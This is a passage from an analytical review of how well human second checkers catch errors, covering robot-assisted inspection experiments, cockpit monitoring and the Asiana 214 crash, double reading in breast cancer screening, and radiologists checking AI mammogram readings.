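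The rarity of unmarked defects may also explain the result, along with reduced motivation. People working alone came across 24 unmarked defects in every quarter of the images. People working with the robot came across none in the first three quarters and five in the last, so they had little practice at finding defects and good reason to stop expecting any. Cymek's 2024 paper notes that people miss rare targets more often than common ones even when they work alone. Airports deal with this by projecting fake weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. If rarity is the cause, planting known errors in the second checker's work may help more than promising feedback.

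The human second checker still improved the result. The robot alone found 91 of the 96 defects, or 95%. Adding the 3.3 that people found, and assuming they left the robot's correct marks in place, brings the total to about 98%, compared with about 80% for people working alone. People were worse at catching the defects the robot missed, but there were only five of these. The benefit could be different with a less reliable first checker, though people might also notice its mistakes and search harder.

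### Trainees, strangers and short sessions

Some evidence from outside the student pool suggests the opposite. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied mostly trainees in materials testing, who learn to find flaws in a component without cutting it open. Participants examined 20 ultrasound images of a copper canister for nuclear waste and had to find and measure 37 signs of possible defects.

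In her first experiment, 29 people did the task twice, once alone and once believing that a colleague would repeat the inspection after them. They performed equally well both times. This is weak evidence against loafing, because they missed only about one of the 37 signs on average, so the task may have been too easy to reveal it. Doing the same task twice may also have led them to treat both rounds alike.

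In the second experiment, 55 people checked a report supposedly written by an earlier inspector. It contained 13 errors: three missing signs, eight wrong measurements and two false alarms. Half the participants were told that the inspector had many years of experience. That made no difference, and participants in both groups rated their own work above the inspector's. They improved on the report by finding missing signs and removing false alarms, but on average made as many measurement errors as it contained. No group worked without an earlier report, so the experiment can't show whether having one made people check more or less carefully.

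Bertović also describes a 2011 study by Marold in which a partner's reputation did matter. People supervising an automated system made less effort when told that their partner was motivated and more when told that the partner might be slacking. Marold's participants had only a description of their partner, whereas Bertović's could see that the inspector got a third of the work wrong. People evidently trust what they see of a colleague's work over what they hear. Double checks in a stable team may therefore get weaker with time, as colleagues learn that they can rely on each other.

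Sessions in the Berlin experiments lasted little more than an hour and a half at most, so people had little time to learn this. In an interview for Robohub's *do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the circuit-board researchers said they expected much greater losses on long routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. The gradual decline in the 2016 experiment fits that expectation, but 48 minutes is a short period from which to predict a working day.

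Knowing that they are being watched can distort professionals' behaviour even more than students'. Bertović describes a study in which experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally cover in far less time, because they feared that their superiors would see the results. They worked at their usual pace once the researchers had promised them anonymity. Bertović kept her own experiments anonymous for this reason, but real inspectors sign their reports, which makes them identifiable and should reduce loafing. Laboratory studies may therefore understate loafing because participants are closely watched, or overstate it because they are anonymous.

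### Partners who can talk

The partners in the Berlin experiments could not talk to each other, so they could not divide the work, point out something odd or argue about a doubtful reading. But not talking protected each of them from the other's mistakes.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (2025), McMullan, Aryal and colleagues had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes in a simulated rail control room, looking for trains on the wrong route. Some pairs checked independently and others collaboratively. The independent checkers identified misrouted trains more accurately. Overall, participants did better when matching one piece of information against another than when analysing and combining several. Interruptions made no detectable difference.

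The experiment involved far more people than any of the Berlin studies, so its result deserves more weight on this point. However, it compared two kinds of pairs, so it does not show whether either kind performs better than one person. The result also does not imply that partners should never talk. They could check separately first and then discuss only the cases on which they disagree, which would keep their initial checks independent and still let them debate the evidence.

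In practice, the two kinds of check are easily confused. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. According to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, their checks range from separate verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. High workloads, interruptions and the lack of a free colleague hinder proper checks, and the completed form looks the same for either kind.

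## Two pilots in airline service

Airline pilots have several advantages over the participants in the Berlin experiments. They train as crews, they have set roles, they can talk to each other, and an error they both miss may kill them. Airlines can't randomly assign passenger flights to one pilot or two, so the evidence from real service comes from cockpit observation, accident investigations and European research on flying with fewer pilots.

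### The pilot flying and the pilot monitoring

On each flight, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who reads out checklists, usually handles the radio, and keeps track of the aircraft's path, its systems and the other pilot's actions. Captains and first officers commonly swap roles between flights, so the junior pilot often monitors the senior one. According to Dismukes and Berman's *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), many airlines used to call the second role "pilot not flying" and changed the name after the US regulator issued guidance on monitoring in 2003.

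Pilots do much of their monitoring aloud. The pilot monitoring makes standard callouts, such as "one thousand to go" when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude at which it should level off. The pilot flying announces changes to the autopilot's settings. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe a three-step routine in which one pilot states an intended action, the other verifies that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. This routine is part of crew resource management, the teamwork training that airlines introduced after a series of accidents in which crews failed to work together. The training also gives both pilots a duty to challenge, meaning they should speak up about a colleague's error whatever their rank.

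This routine is a non-blinded check. It suits a moving aircraft, where two pilots can't work through every decision separately, but it also means the second pilot often starts from the first one's understanding of the situation.

### What an observer saw on 60 flights

Ben Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines from the spare seat in the cockpit. He noted every departure from written procedure he could see, however small, and whether anyone corrected it. He counted 899 departures, or about 15 per flight: 194 in the use of checklists, 391 in monitoring and 314 in operating the aircraft. Each flight offers so many opportunities for error that the crews probably did more than 99% of their tasks as prescribed.

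Only 18% of the deviations were corrected. The pilot who had not deviated made 63% of those corrections, and so corrected about 11% of all deviations. The rest of the corrections came from the pilot who had deviated or from people such as air traffic controllers. That 11% rate is low, but it understates how much the pilots noticed. Berman couldn't tell whether a pilot had missed a colleague's deviation or had seen it and let it pass, and many of the deviations were trivial. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Dismukes and Berman also cite an earlier audit of airline flights in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which they caught 63%.

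The catch rate varied enormously with the type of deviation:

| Type of deviation | Number seen | Number corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong settings on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Aircraft systems set up wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Failure to monitor the aircraft's state or position | 67 | 9 | 13% |
| Late or missing callout | 211 | 12 | 6% |
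| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 | 1% |

(The figure of nine is calculated from the totals for all monitoring deviations.) Controllers probably caught many of the coordination failures, but the overall pattern is clear. A wrong setting stays on the panel for the other pilot to see, but a skipped check leaves no visible sign, so the other pilot may go on believing that two people have checked when only one or neither has.

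The most common lapse involved the "one thousand to go" call, which crews left out or made only after an automatic chime on about a third of the occasions that called for it. This usually did no harm, because the autopilot levelled the aircraft correctly. But the call is meant to be independent of the automation, and a pilot who waits for the chime is no longer checking the automation. If someone has set the system up wrongly and the chime doesn't sound, the pilot may not make the call, which would be an omission error.

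Dismukes and Berman offer several explanations for poor monitoring, though they call them somewhat speculative. Pilots often have to monitor while doing something else, and time pressure makes them rush. They also expect a switch to be in the right position because it nearly always is, so they may look at it without noticing that it is wrong. One captain answered "On" to a checklist item that was off. Pilots may also think they remember setting a switch when they are remembering an earlier flight.

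Challenging a colleague can also strain relations between the pilots. A first officer who points out every trivial slip can create a tense cockpit, and a captain who does so can discourage the first officer from speaking. Monitoring captains corrected 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while monitoring first officers corrected only 12.1%. The observations can't show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often. Simple deference doesn't explain all the data, because first officers who were flying responded to 8.5% of the captain's monitoring lapses, slightly more than the 6.2% for captains who were flying.

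The study also could not test for social loafing, because nobody flew alone. Crews on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight, against 13.9 for other crews, which offers some reassurance that familiar colleagues don't stop checking each other. But familiar crews could make fewer errors while also catching a smaller share of them. Every crew also knew that Berman was watching, so unobserved crews may be less careful.

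The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had raised the same problem in 1994. According to Dismukes and Berman, it found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of the major airline accidents over 12 years that it attributed to crew error. Accident records contain mostly cases where the second pilot failed to catch an error, because errors caught in time usually don't lead to accidents. The 84% is therefore not the share of all errors that second pilots miss. The accident reports also lacked the detail to show whether a pilot had missed the error or had noticed it but said nothing.

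### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, in good weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes the crew. The pilot flying was an experienced captain new to the 777, with 33.5 hours of supervised airline flying in it. The pilot monitoring had more than 3,200 hours in the 777 but was on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer sat behind them as an observer.

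The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. He had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the autopilot began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control the speed.

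None of the three men noticed the change to HOLD. The NTSB concluded in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that the pilot flying had not called out the autopilot mode he selected, and that the instructor was probably attending to the wing flaps at that moment. The pilot flying also believed that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed. Other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings, so a second pilot from the same airline might well make the same mistake.

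The timings below come from the cockpit recording, which Gregor and a team of investigators transcribed in *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (2013). The speeds come from Lacagnina's account.

| Seconds before impact | Speed in knots | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 137 (the target) | The aircraft passed 500 feet with its engines at idle |
| 17 | about 130 | The instructor said, "It's low" |
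| 11 | 120 | An automatic warning sounded |
| 8 | 114 | The instructor said "speed" and pushed the thrust levers forward |
| 4 | 103 | The stall warning began, and the instructor then called for a go-around |

*Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports an NTSB investigator's estimate that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24. If counted from when the speed fell below its target at 500 feet, these delays roughly match the times of the instructor's remark and the automatic warning.

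The instructor therefore noticed first and added power, but he did so about nine seconds after his remark, when the aircraft was already too low and slow to climb away. The remark was also ambiguous. The pilot flying apparently took "low" to mean height and raised the nose, which reduced the speed further. "Ten knots slow" would have been much harder to misunderstand. Dismukes and Berman recommend specific callouts like this, and on their 60 flights no monitoring pilot made one during an unstable approach.

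Having two captains at the controls also made it unclear who should act. According to Rosenkrans, the instructor took over some of the flying pilot's initiative, while the trainee became unusually deferential. Each believed that the other was responsible for abandoning the landing. This differs from social loafing, because both pilots were working hard. The instructor was completing the landing checklist at about the time the speed fell below the target, just as Skitka's student co-pilots were occupied with arithmetic.

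The third man, an observer, warned repeatedly that the aircraft was descending too fast, and the pilots responded slowly. He later explained that Asiana limited the descent rate to 1,000 feet per minute below 1,000 feet. This gave him a definite number to check, but like the others, he missed the change in the autothrottle.

The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of speed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The accident can't show how much each factor contributed, but it shows that three trained people can miss the same change in an automated system. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the airline called for stricter use of callouts, closer supervision of new instructors and more flying by hand.

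### The case for keeping the second pilot

Berman saw many cases of one pilot catching the other's mistake, though these rarely make the news. On one take-off the captain forgot to engage the autothrottle, and the first officer noticed and switched it on as the aircraft passed 80 knots. Another first officer stopped a captain from shutting down an engine at the gate when the aircraft's auxiliary power unit was out of service. The second pilot also shares the work. In the Boeing 737 simulator comparison, pairs handled failures better than pilots flying alone.

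The second pilot can also take over if the first collapses, unless the same cause disables both. On a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in 2005, both pilots missed a wrongly set pressurisation switch during their preparations and on two later checklists. They then mistook the cabin pressure warning for a different one. They kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

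Manufacturers have nevertheless proposed long-haul flights on which one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit throughout, and concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. Its five main concerns were detecting that the lone pilot is incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking (sleep inertia), the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs such as using the toilet.

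*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes some of the difficulties. The sleeping pilot would be away from the controls for two hours or more, compared with at most 45 minutes for the short rests pilots may take now. If something went wrong, the lone pilot would have to deal with it while briefing a colleague who had just woken up. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. In one simulator experiment, crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest, and in another, most participants struggled to follow the prescribed recovery period.

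EASA has not ruled out that future technology could make the arrangement safe. Rutten and colleagues couldn't estimate how well some of the planned systems would work because manufacturers hadn't given them the details. EASA now wants companies to develop such technology and prove it in cockpits that still have two pilots.

### How much of this protects against automation bias

Four of EASA's five concerns are about a pilot who is ill, tired, half awake or out of the seat. They would justify a second pilot even if the automation never misled anyone. Only the fifth, the loss of cross-checks, directly concerns automation bias, and EASA's conclusion gives no figure for how many automation errors a second pilot catches. The strong case for two pilots therefore provides little evidence that a second checker would reduce automation bias in a job where nobody needs to take over an aircraft.

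The best evidence on that question still comes from simulators. *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), a review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, reports that 19 of 20 experienced crews shut down an engine after a false fire warning of the kind Mosier and colleagues used. Yet the same pilots said in questionnaires that an automated warning alone would not be enough to convince them.

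After deciding to shut the engine down, the crews carefully verified that they had the correct one. This cross-check protected them against pulling the wrong lever, but it came after they had accepted the warning. Berman observed a similar pattern. Crews corrected most wrong settings on the autopilot's panel but few failures to monitor what the aircraft was doing.

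## Two human readers in breast screening

Breast-screening programmes have records of hundreds of thousands of cases that two people checked, and their follow-up shows many of the cancers that both missed. In the studies below, both readers were human and worked without a machine's assessment, so the results show how often one person catches another's misses, but not how often people defer to a machine.

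### How two readers assess a mammogram

A screening mammogram usually consists of two X-ray images of each breast, one from above and one from the side. The reader compares them with any earlier images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. This takes 33 to 48 seconds on average, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). Screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred.

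A second reader then assesses the same images. The NHS Breast Screening Programme in England makes this mandatory but lets each service choose whether to blind the second reader. If a service does, the software shows only that the first reader has entered an opinion, although paper notes may still reveal what that opinion was.

When the two readers disagree about whether to recall a woman, some programmes always recall her. In others, the readers discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or a third reader or a panel arbitrates. Some English services also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged, to lower a high recall rate.

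The word "independent" causes confusion in this literature. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) uses it for non-blinded reading, in which the second reader knows the first reader's verdict. Some later Dutch work does the same, but Spanish researchers use it for two radiologists who read separately.

### What the second reader added in the Netherlands

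Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screens in the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each screen, the second blinded to the first's reading. The programme recalled every woman either radiologist flagged.

| | First reader | Added by second reader | Both readers |
|---|---|---|---|
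| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |

The second reader raised the number of detected cancers by 13%, with about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader's recalls. Most of the women flagged only by the second reader needed only further imaging, but 108 had a biopsy that found no cancer.

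The share of the first reader's misses that the second reader caught is harder to estimate. Over about two years, another 162 cancers appeared between a negative screen and the next round (interval cancers). The programme found six more because the staff who took the images had flagged them. If all of these count as missed by both readers, the first reader missed 250 of 866 cancers and the second caught 82 of the 250, or a third. Two equally good readers whose misses were independent would both have missed about 8% of the cancers, but these pairs missed 19%.

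But some interval cancers grow after the screen, so no reader could have seen them. If none of the 162 had been visible, the second reader would have caught 82 of 88 misses. The share of misses the second reader caught therefore lies between a third and nine-tenths. That range is too wide to show how often the two readers missed the same visible cancers. Even a precise share would not carry over to an algorithm's errors, which may fall on different cases.

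The extra cancers may also matter less than the others. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some low-grade cancers would never have harmed the woman, and finding them exposes her to unnecessary treatment.

### False alarms and arbitration

Recalling every woman whom either reader flags increases detection, but the increase could come from the second reader's skill or simply from a lower threshold for recall. Among the eight Dutch radiologists Duijm and colleagues studied, those who recalled more women also found a larger share of the cancers (a correlation of 0.75). A single reader who recalled 3.6% of women instead of 3.0% might therefore have found some of the 82 extra cancers.

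The threshold explanation probably doesn't fully account for results from England. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), a study led by Sian Taylor-Phillips, covered 805,206 women at centres that arbitrated disagreements. The first reader flagged 4.76% of the women, and at least one of the two readers flagged 6.19%. Arbitration cut the recall rate to 4.08%. The programme still found 7,055 cancers, 627 of which only the second reader had flagged. Compared with the first reader's verdicts, double reading with arbitration recalled about 5,400 fewer women and found several hundred more cancers, which a lower threshold alone could not achieve.

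The readers and arbiters together find the extra cancers, so the number of false alarms per extra cancer detected depends heavily on how a programme settles disagreements. The 627 is a gross figure that does not subtract the cancers missed when an arbiter clears a woman whom the first reader had correctly flagged.

### Whether the second reader should know the first verdict

Klompenhouwer and colleagues tested blinding in a 2015 study in the Netherlands. The programme alternated monthly between blinded reading (44,491 screens) and non-blinded reading (42,996 screens), and recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods among 1.12 million women at 43 English centres, all of which arbitrated disagreements.

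| | Dutch, blinded | Dutch, non-blinded | English, blinded | English, non-blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Programme sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

(Programme sensitivity is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected. The Dutch study counted interval cancers for two years and the English one for three.)

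For every 1,000 Dutch women, blinding led to 0.9 more detected cancers, 0.6 fewer interval cancers and 4.4 more recalls. The difference in detected cancers was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14), but the difference in sensitivity was (*p* = 0.01). The fall in interval cancers is more persuasive than the rise in detected cancers, because a higher detection rate could come from finding harmless cancers, while interval cancers are usually found because they cause symptoms.

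In England, blinding the second reader was associated with slightly fewer recalls and no detectable difference in sensitivity. How each programme handled disagreements explains much of the contrast in recalls. In the Dutch system, one reader's flag is enough for a recall, so a second reader who copies it changes nothing. In England, copying makes the readers agree, so the case usually skips arbitration and a false alarm leads to a recall. Cooper and colleagues found signs of this copying. When the first reader had flagged a woman at her first screen, the second reader also flagged her in 74.7% of cases if they could see the first reader's verdict and 69.8% if they could not.

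Copying a decision to clear a woman is more dangerous, because it can cause a cancer to be missed under either system. The English second readers apparently did not do this, since they flagged about 2.3% of the first-time attenders whom the first reader had cleared, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. The lower Dutch recall rate without blinding suggests that second readers there did defer to clearances. They may have done so because overruling a clearance sent the woman straight to hospital, whereas in England it only sent the case to an arbiter.

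The English comparison is also weaker evidence about blinding, because most centres mainly used one method. First readers recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though they had no earlier decision to copy. Either the centres differed in other ways, or first readers behaved differently when they knew a colleague would see their decision.

Klompenhouwer's team later asked third readers to arbitrate the Dutch disagreements retrospectively. Cooper and colleagues report that blinded reading with arbitration would have detected 76% of cancers and recalled 2.2% of women. Non-blinded reading without arbitration had detected the same share but recalled 2.8%. On these figures, a programme would have fewer false alarms if it blinded the second reader and used arbitration than if it showed the second reader the first verdict and did not arbitrate.

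But arbitration would also have missed some cancers, cutting detection under blinded reading from 7.4 to 6.8 per 1,000 women. The English second readers' 627 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000, so a loss of 0.6 per 1,000 in England would cancel most of the gain. The Dutch arbiters were judging old cases, where their decisions did not affect patients' care, and arbiters in a working clinic may be more cautious about deciding not to recall a woman.

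### Who the second reader is

Readers differ greatly in the share of cancers they detect, so the value of a second reader depends on who it is. In Duijm and colleagues' study of 106,093 film screens, individual radiologists detected between 51.5% and 75% of the cancers. The second reader could see the first reader's opinion but tried not to look before deciding. Double reading found 37 more cancers than single reading, and two breast-imaging specialists accounted for 25 of them.

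In the same study, two radiographers, the staff who take the images, also read every mammogram. Recalling every woman they flagged would have added 87 cancers to the number a single radiologist detected, more than twice as many as a second radiologist added. This may be because radiographers notice different things from radiologists, which would fit Littlewood and Miller's theory that diverse checkers complement each other. But the radiographers were two extra readers rather than one, and acting on all their flags would have meant recalling 1.96% of women, compared with 1.36% for two radiologists who settled disagreements by discussion.

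The second check can be weaker when the first reader is more senior. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 Scottish screens. The second reader started out blinded but could choose to see the first reader's opinion and identity. Pairs agreed more when the first reader was more experienced, and less when the second was. Junior readers were probably looking at their seniors' opinions and following them, since experience alone would affect agreement the same way in either order, but the records don't show who looked. Pairs who agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers, but the study left out interval cancers, which are the best evidence of what both readers missed.

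### The Spanish doubts about cost

In *Double versus single reading of mammograms in a breast cancer screening programme* (2016), Margarita Posso and her colleagues analysed 57,157 digital mammograms and questioned whether the second reader was worth paying for. Double reading with consensus and arbitration found 4.6 cancers per 1,000 women, against 4.2 for the first reader alone, and cost 15% more. Posso's doctoral thesis, *Cribado poblacional del cáncer de mama* (Posso Rivera, 2017), reports that double reading also produced 181 more false alarms.

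Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, examined 28,636 screens in Barcelona. Two readers found 148 cancers, and the first reader alone would have found 137. Each of the eleven extra cancers cost €16,684 to detect, compared with an average of €8,287 per cancer with one reader. Neither study found a statistically significant gain in detection, and the group concluded that single reading might save money without finding appreciably fewer cancers.

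The Barcelona study's significance test was poorly suited to this question. Its *p* value of 0.768 comes from a test that treats the three reading strategies as if each had been used on different women, but all three were used on the same women. Coolen and colleagues used a paired test, which includes only the cases on which the two methods differ. If double reading in Barcelona found eleven extra cancers and lost none, a paired test would give a *p* value of about 0.001. Posso and colleagues say that their study may have been too small to detect the expected difference.

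The size of the gain in Barcelona was in fact quite ordinary:

| Study | How disagreements were settled | Cancers per 1,000: first reader | Cancers per 1,000: two readers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coolen and colleagues | Recall every case | 6.2 | 7.0 | 13% |
| *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* | Arbitration | 8.0 | 8.8 | 10% |
| Posso and colleagues | Consensus or arbitration | 4.8 | 5.2 | 8% |
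| Duijm and colleagues | Consensus | 4.6 | 5.0 | 7% |

(The English first-reader figure leaves out any cancers that the first reader flagged and arbiters released.)

The main disagreement is over whether a gain of roughly a tenth justifies the expense. The figure of €16,684 is uncertain because it is based on only eleven cancers, and chance variation alone could put it anywhere from about €9,000 to €33,000. Comparing it with the average cost per cancer doesn't help much either, since the last cancers a programme finds nearly always cost more than the average one. A proper answer would require measuring the extra years of healthy life that earlier detection brings, which the study did not do. Costs also vary between countries. Coolen and colleagues estimated the cost of a Dutch screen at €66 in 2014, with less than a tenth of that going to the radiologists, and doubted that using one radiologist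 instead of two would save much.

The European Commission's expert group recommended double reading with consensus or arbitration, but only conditionally, because most of the evidence came from film mammography. It found no estimate of the effect on deaths from breast cancer.

### The safety-net problem

None of these studies observed anyone reading alone. Each used the first reader's verdicts from a double-reading programme as a stand-in for single reading. But first readers know that a colleague will look at the same images, so they may read faster than they would alone, or clear a doubtful case because someone else will see it. They may also flag cases more freely where an arbiter can release them later. Their verdicts may therefore differ from those they would give if the second reader were removed. Coolen and colleagues list this among their study's limitations, and Radiology Business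 quotes a similar warning to policymakers from Taylor-Phillips and her colleagues.

The Dutch second reader's real contribution could be smaller or larger than 82 cancers. It was smaller if people take more care when nobody checks their work after them, but a lone reader would have to find a third of the 250 cancers that first readers missed for the contribution to disappear. A second reader may also keep the first one careful. Double reading quickly shows people what they overlooked, because a colleague's flag leads to tests within weeks. A lone reader's misses are discovered only when a cancer appears later, so single readers might get worse over time, which would make the second reader's contribution larger than 82 cancers.

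In the Berlin experiments on checking in turn, first checkers worked as hard as people working alone, which suggests that the distortion is small. But those participants were new to the arrangement, while many radiologists have worked with a second reader for their whole careers.

A direct test would randomly assign women to one reader or two, tell the single readers that nobody would read the mammograms after them, and then count interval cancers. Single reading is normal in the United States, as de Vries and colleagues note, but screening there differs in other ways, so comparing countries is a poor substitute for a trial. The trial would need about 150,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one in the Dutch data.

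## A human reader who checks an AI's first reading

An AI that replaces the first radiologist may make different mistakes from a human, and the second reader may trust its readings more or less than a colleague's. A team in Strasbourg studied both possibilities by giving the same radiologists some first readings from an AI and some from humans.

### The Strasbourg experiment

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had a total of 95 cancers. Five radiologists and a commercial AI called Breast-SlimView marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then acted as second readers. For each case, a computer randomly decided whether the second reader received marks from the AI or from one of the five radiologists, and whether the second reader was told which. All marks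 were plain boxes, whatever their source. The second reader could keep, delete or add boxes, and that decision was final, with no arbitration.

All four second readers assessed every woman once. Counting each breast separately, this makes 1,760 double readings:

| First reading | Number | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 20 found |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 removed |
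| Correct detection | 316 | 13 dropped |
| Correct all-clear | 998 | 55 turned into false alarms |

The second readers corrected 213 errors and introduced 68, a clear improvement, but they also left more than half of the first readers' errors in place. The results depended on who had read first:

| | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: first reader alone | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Sensitivity: final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
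| Specificity: first reader alone | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Specificity: final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Share of all breasts judged correctly: first reader alone | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Share of all breasts judged correctly: final decision | 80.8% | 85.0% |

The paper's abstract reports 85.2%, 79.5% and 80.8% as the AI's own results. But those figures match the final decisions, made after a radiologist had corrected the AI, so anyone who reads only the abstract will overestimate the AI.

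The figures for first readers alone are also less certain than those for final decisions, because they imply about 306 false alarms among the first readings, whereas the double readings contain 394. The figures for final decisions agree with the double readings.

### Better checking but worse decisions

Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first. Yet when the researchers compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about 2.1 times as high with the AI first. (Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean that readers were right twice as often.)

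Both results can be true because the AI gave the second readers more mistakes to correct. Suppose the AI misjudges 26 breasts in every 100 and a human first reader misjudges 15, rates close to those reported. If the second reader fixes half of the AI's mistakes and a third of the human's, 13 errors remain when the AI reads first and 10 when the human does. The second reader corrects the AI more effectively, but patients still get worse decisions when the AI reads first.

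The size of this gap depends on the AI's threshold for marking a possible cancer. The researchers set this threshold to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, and at that level the AI raised many more false alarms. A stricter threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the AI would probably have marked fewer cancers.

Sossavi and colleagues interpret the odds ratio as a sign that radiologists check an AI's reading more closely than a colleague's. Another explanation is that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. Some of its boxes contained only normal tissue. Second readers removed 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. A radiologist's false alarm is more likely to be about something that would also worry a colleague. Two radiologists agreed on 92.8% of breasts, compared with 80.3% for the AI and a radiologist.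 Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts that two checkers do better together when they find different cases hard, even if the second reader trusts an AI and a colleague equally. Random assignment can't separate the two explanations, because it didn't make the AI's mistakes as hard to spot as the radiologists'.

The better checking mostly removed false alarms. All 13 correct detections that second readers dropped came from the AI, and most were small masses or subtle asymmetries. The final sensitivities correspond to roughly 28 missed cancers with the AI first and 17 with a human first. Without the dropped detections, the AI-first figure would have been about 15, so these drops account for the whole difference. Readers who have to delete many false boxes may start deleting true ones too. However, the 13 dropped detections could represent only a few tumours, since several readers could drop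 the same one.

These rates would not carry over to a screening programme. More than a third of the women had cancer, far more than in normal screening, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Even after adjustment to a normal cancer rate, the recall rate would have been 20.8% with the AI first and 16.8% with a human first, compared with about 4% in English programmes. One author works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI. This matters less for the main result, which is unfavourable to the product, than for the favourable interpretation of the second readers' behaviour.

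### Telling the second reader who read first

When second readers knew who had read first, their correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages are consistent with 60 and 84 corrections out of 440 readings each, so they are shares of all readings, not of errors. Knowing who had read first also improved the final decisions, with an odds ratio of 1.42, which corresponds to about 85% correct instead of 80%. This improvement is roughly as large as the difference between a human and an AI first reader.

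According to the abstract, readers made the extra corrections because they knew the first reader was an AI. But the analysis of final decisions combined AI and human first readers, so it can't show whether disclosure helped more with one than the other. Disclosure did not noticeably affect the number of dropped cancers, which was seven with disclosure and six without.

Before they started, the second readers had also received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. Such a briefing may need to be blunt to work. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that a strong warning about a computer aid's mistakes reduced over-reliance on it, while a milder one had no effect. Labelling a reading as an AI's may therefore achieve less if readers haven't been told how that AI fails.

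In two other randomised trials, the second readers never learned who had made the first assessment. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three senior radiologists checked diagnoses that an AI or junior radiologists had made from newborns' brain scans. The seniors could not tell which was which. They changed 5.5% of the AI's diagnoses and 20.7% of the juniors', and the final diagnoses were almost equally accurate (97.5% and 97.9%).

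The seniors probably changed fewer of the AI's diagnoses than the juniors' mainly because fewer were wrong, since the AI outperformed the juniors when each worked alone. But the seniors may also have checked the AI's diagnoses less carefully. If every change corrected an error, they fixed 42 of the AI's 61 errors (69%) and 158 of the juniors' 174 (91%). The AI's errors may just have been harder to see, but this is the reverse of the Strasbourg result.

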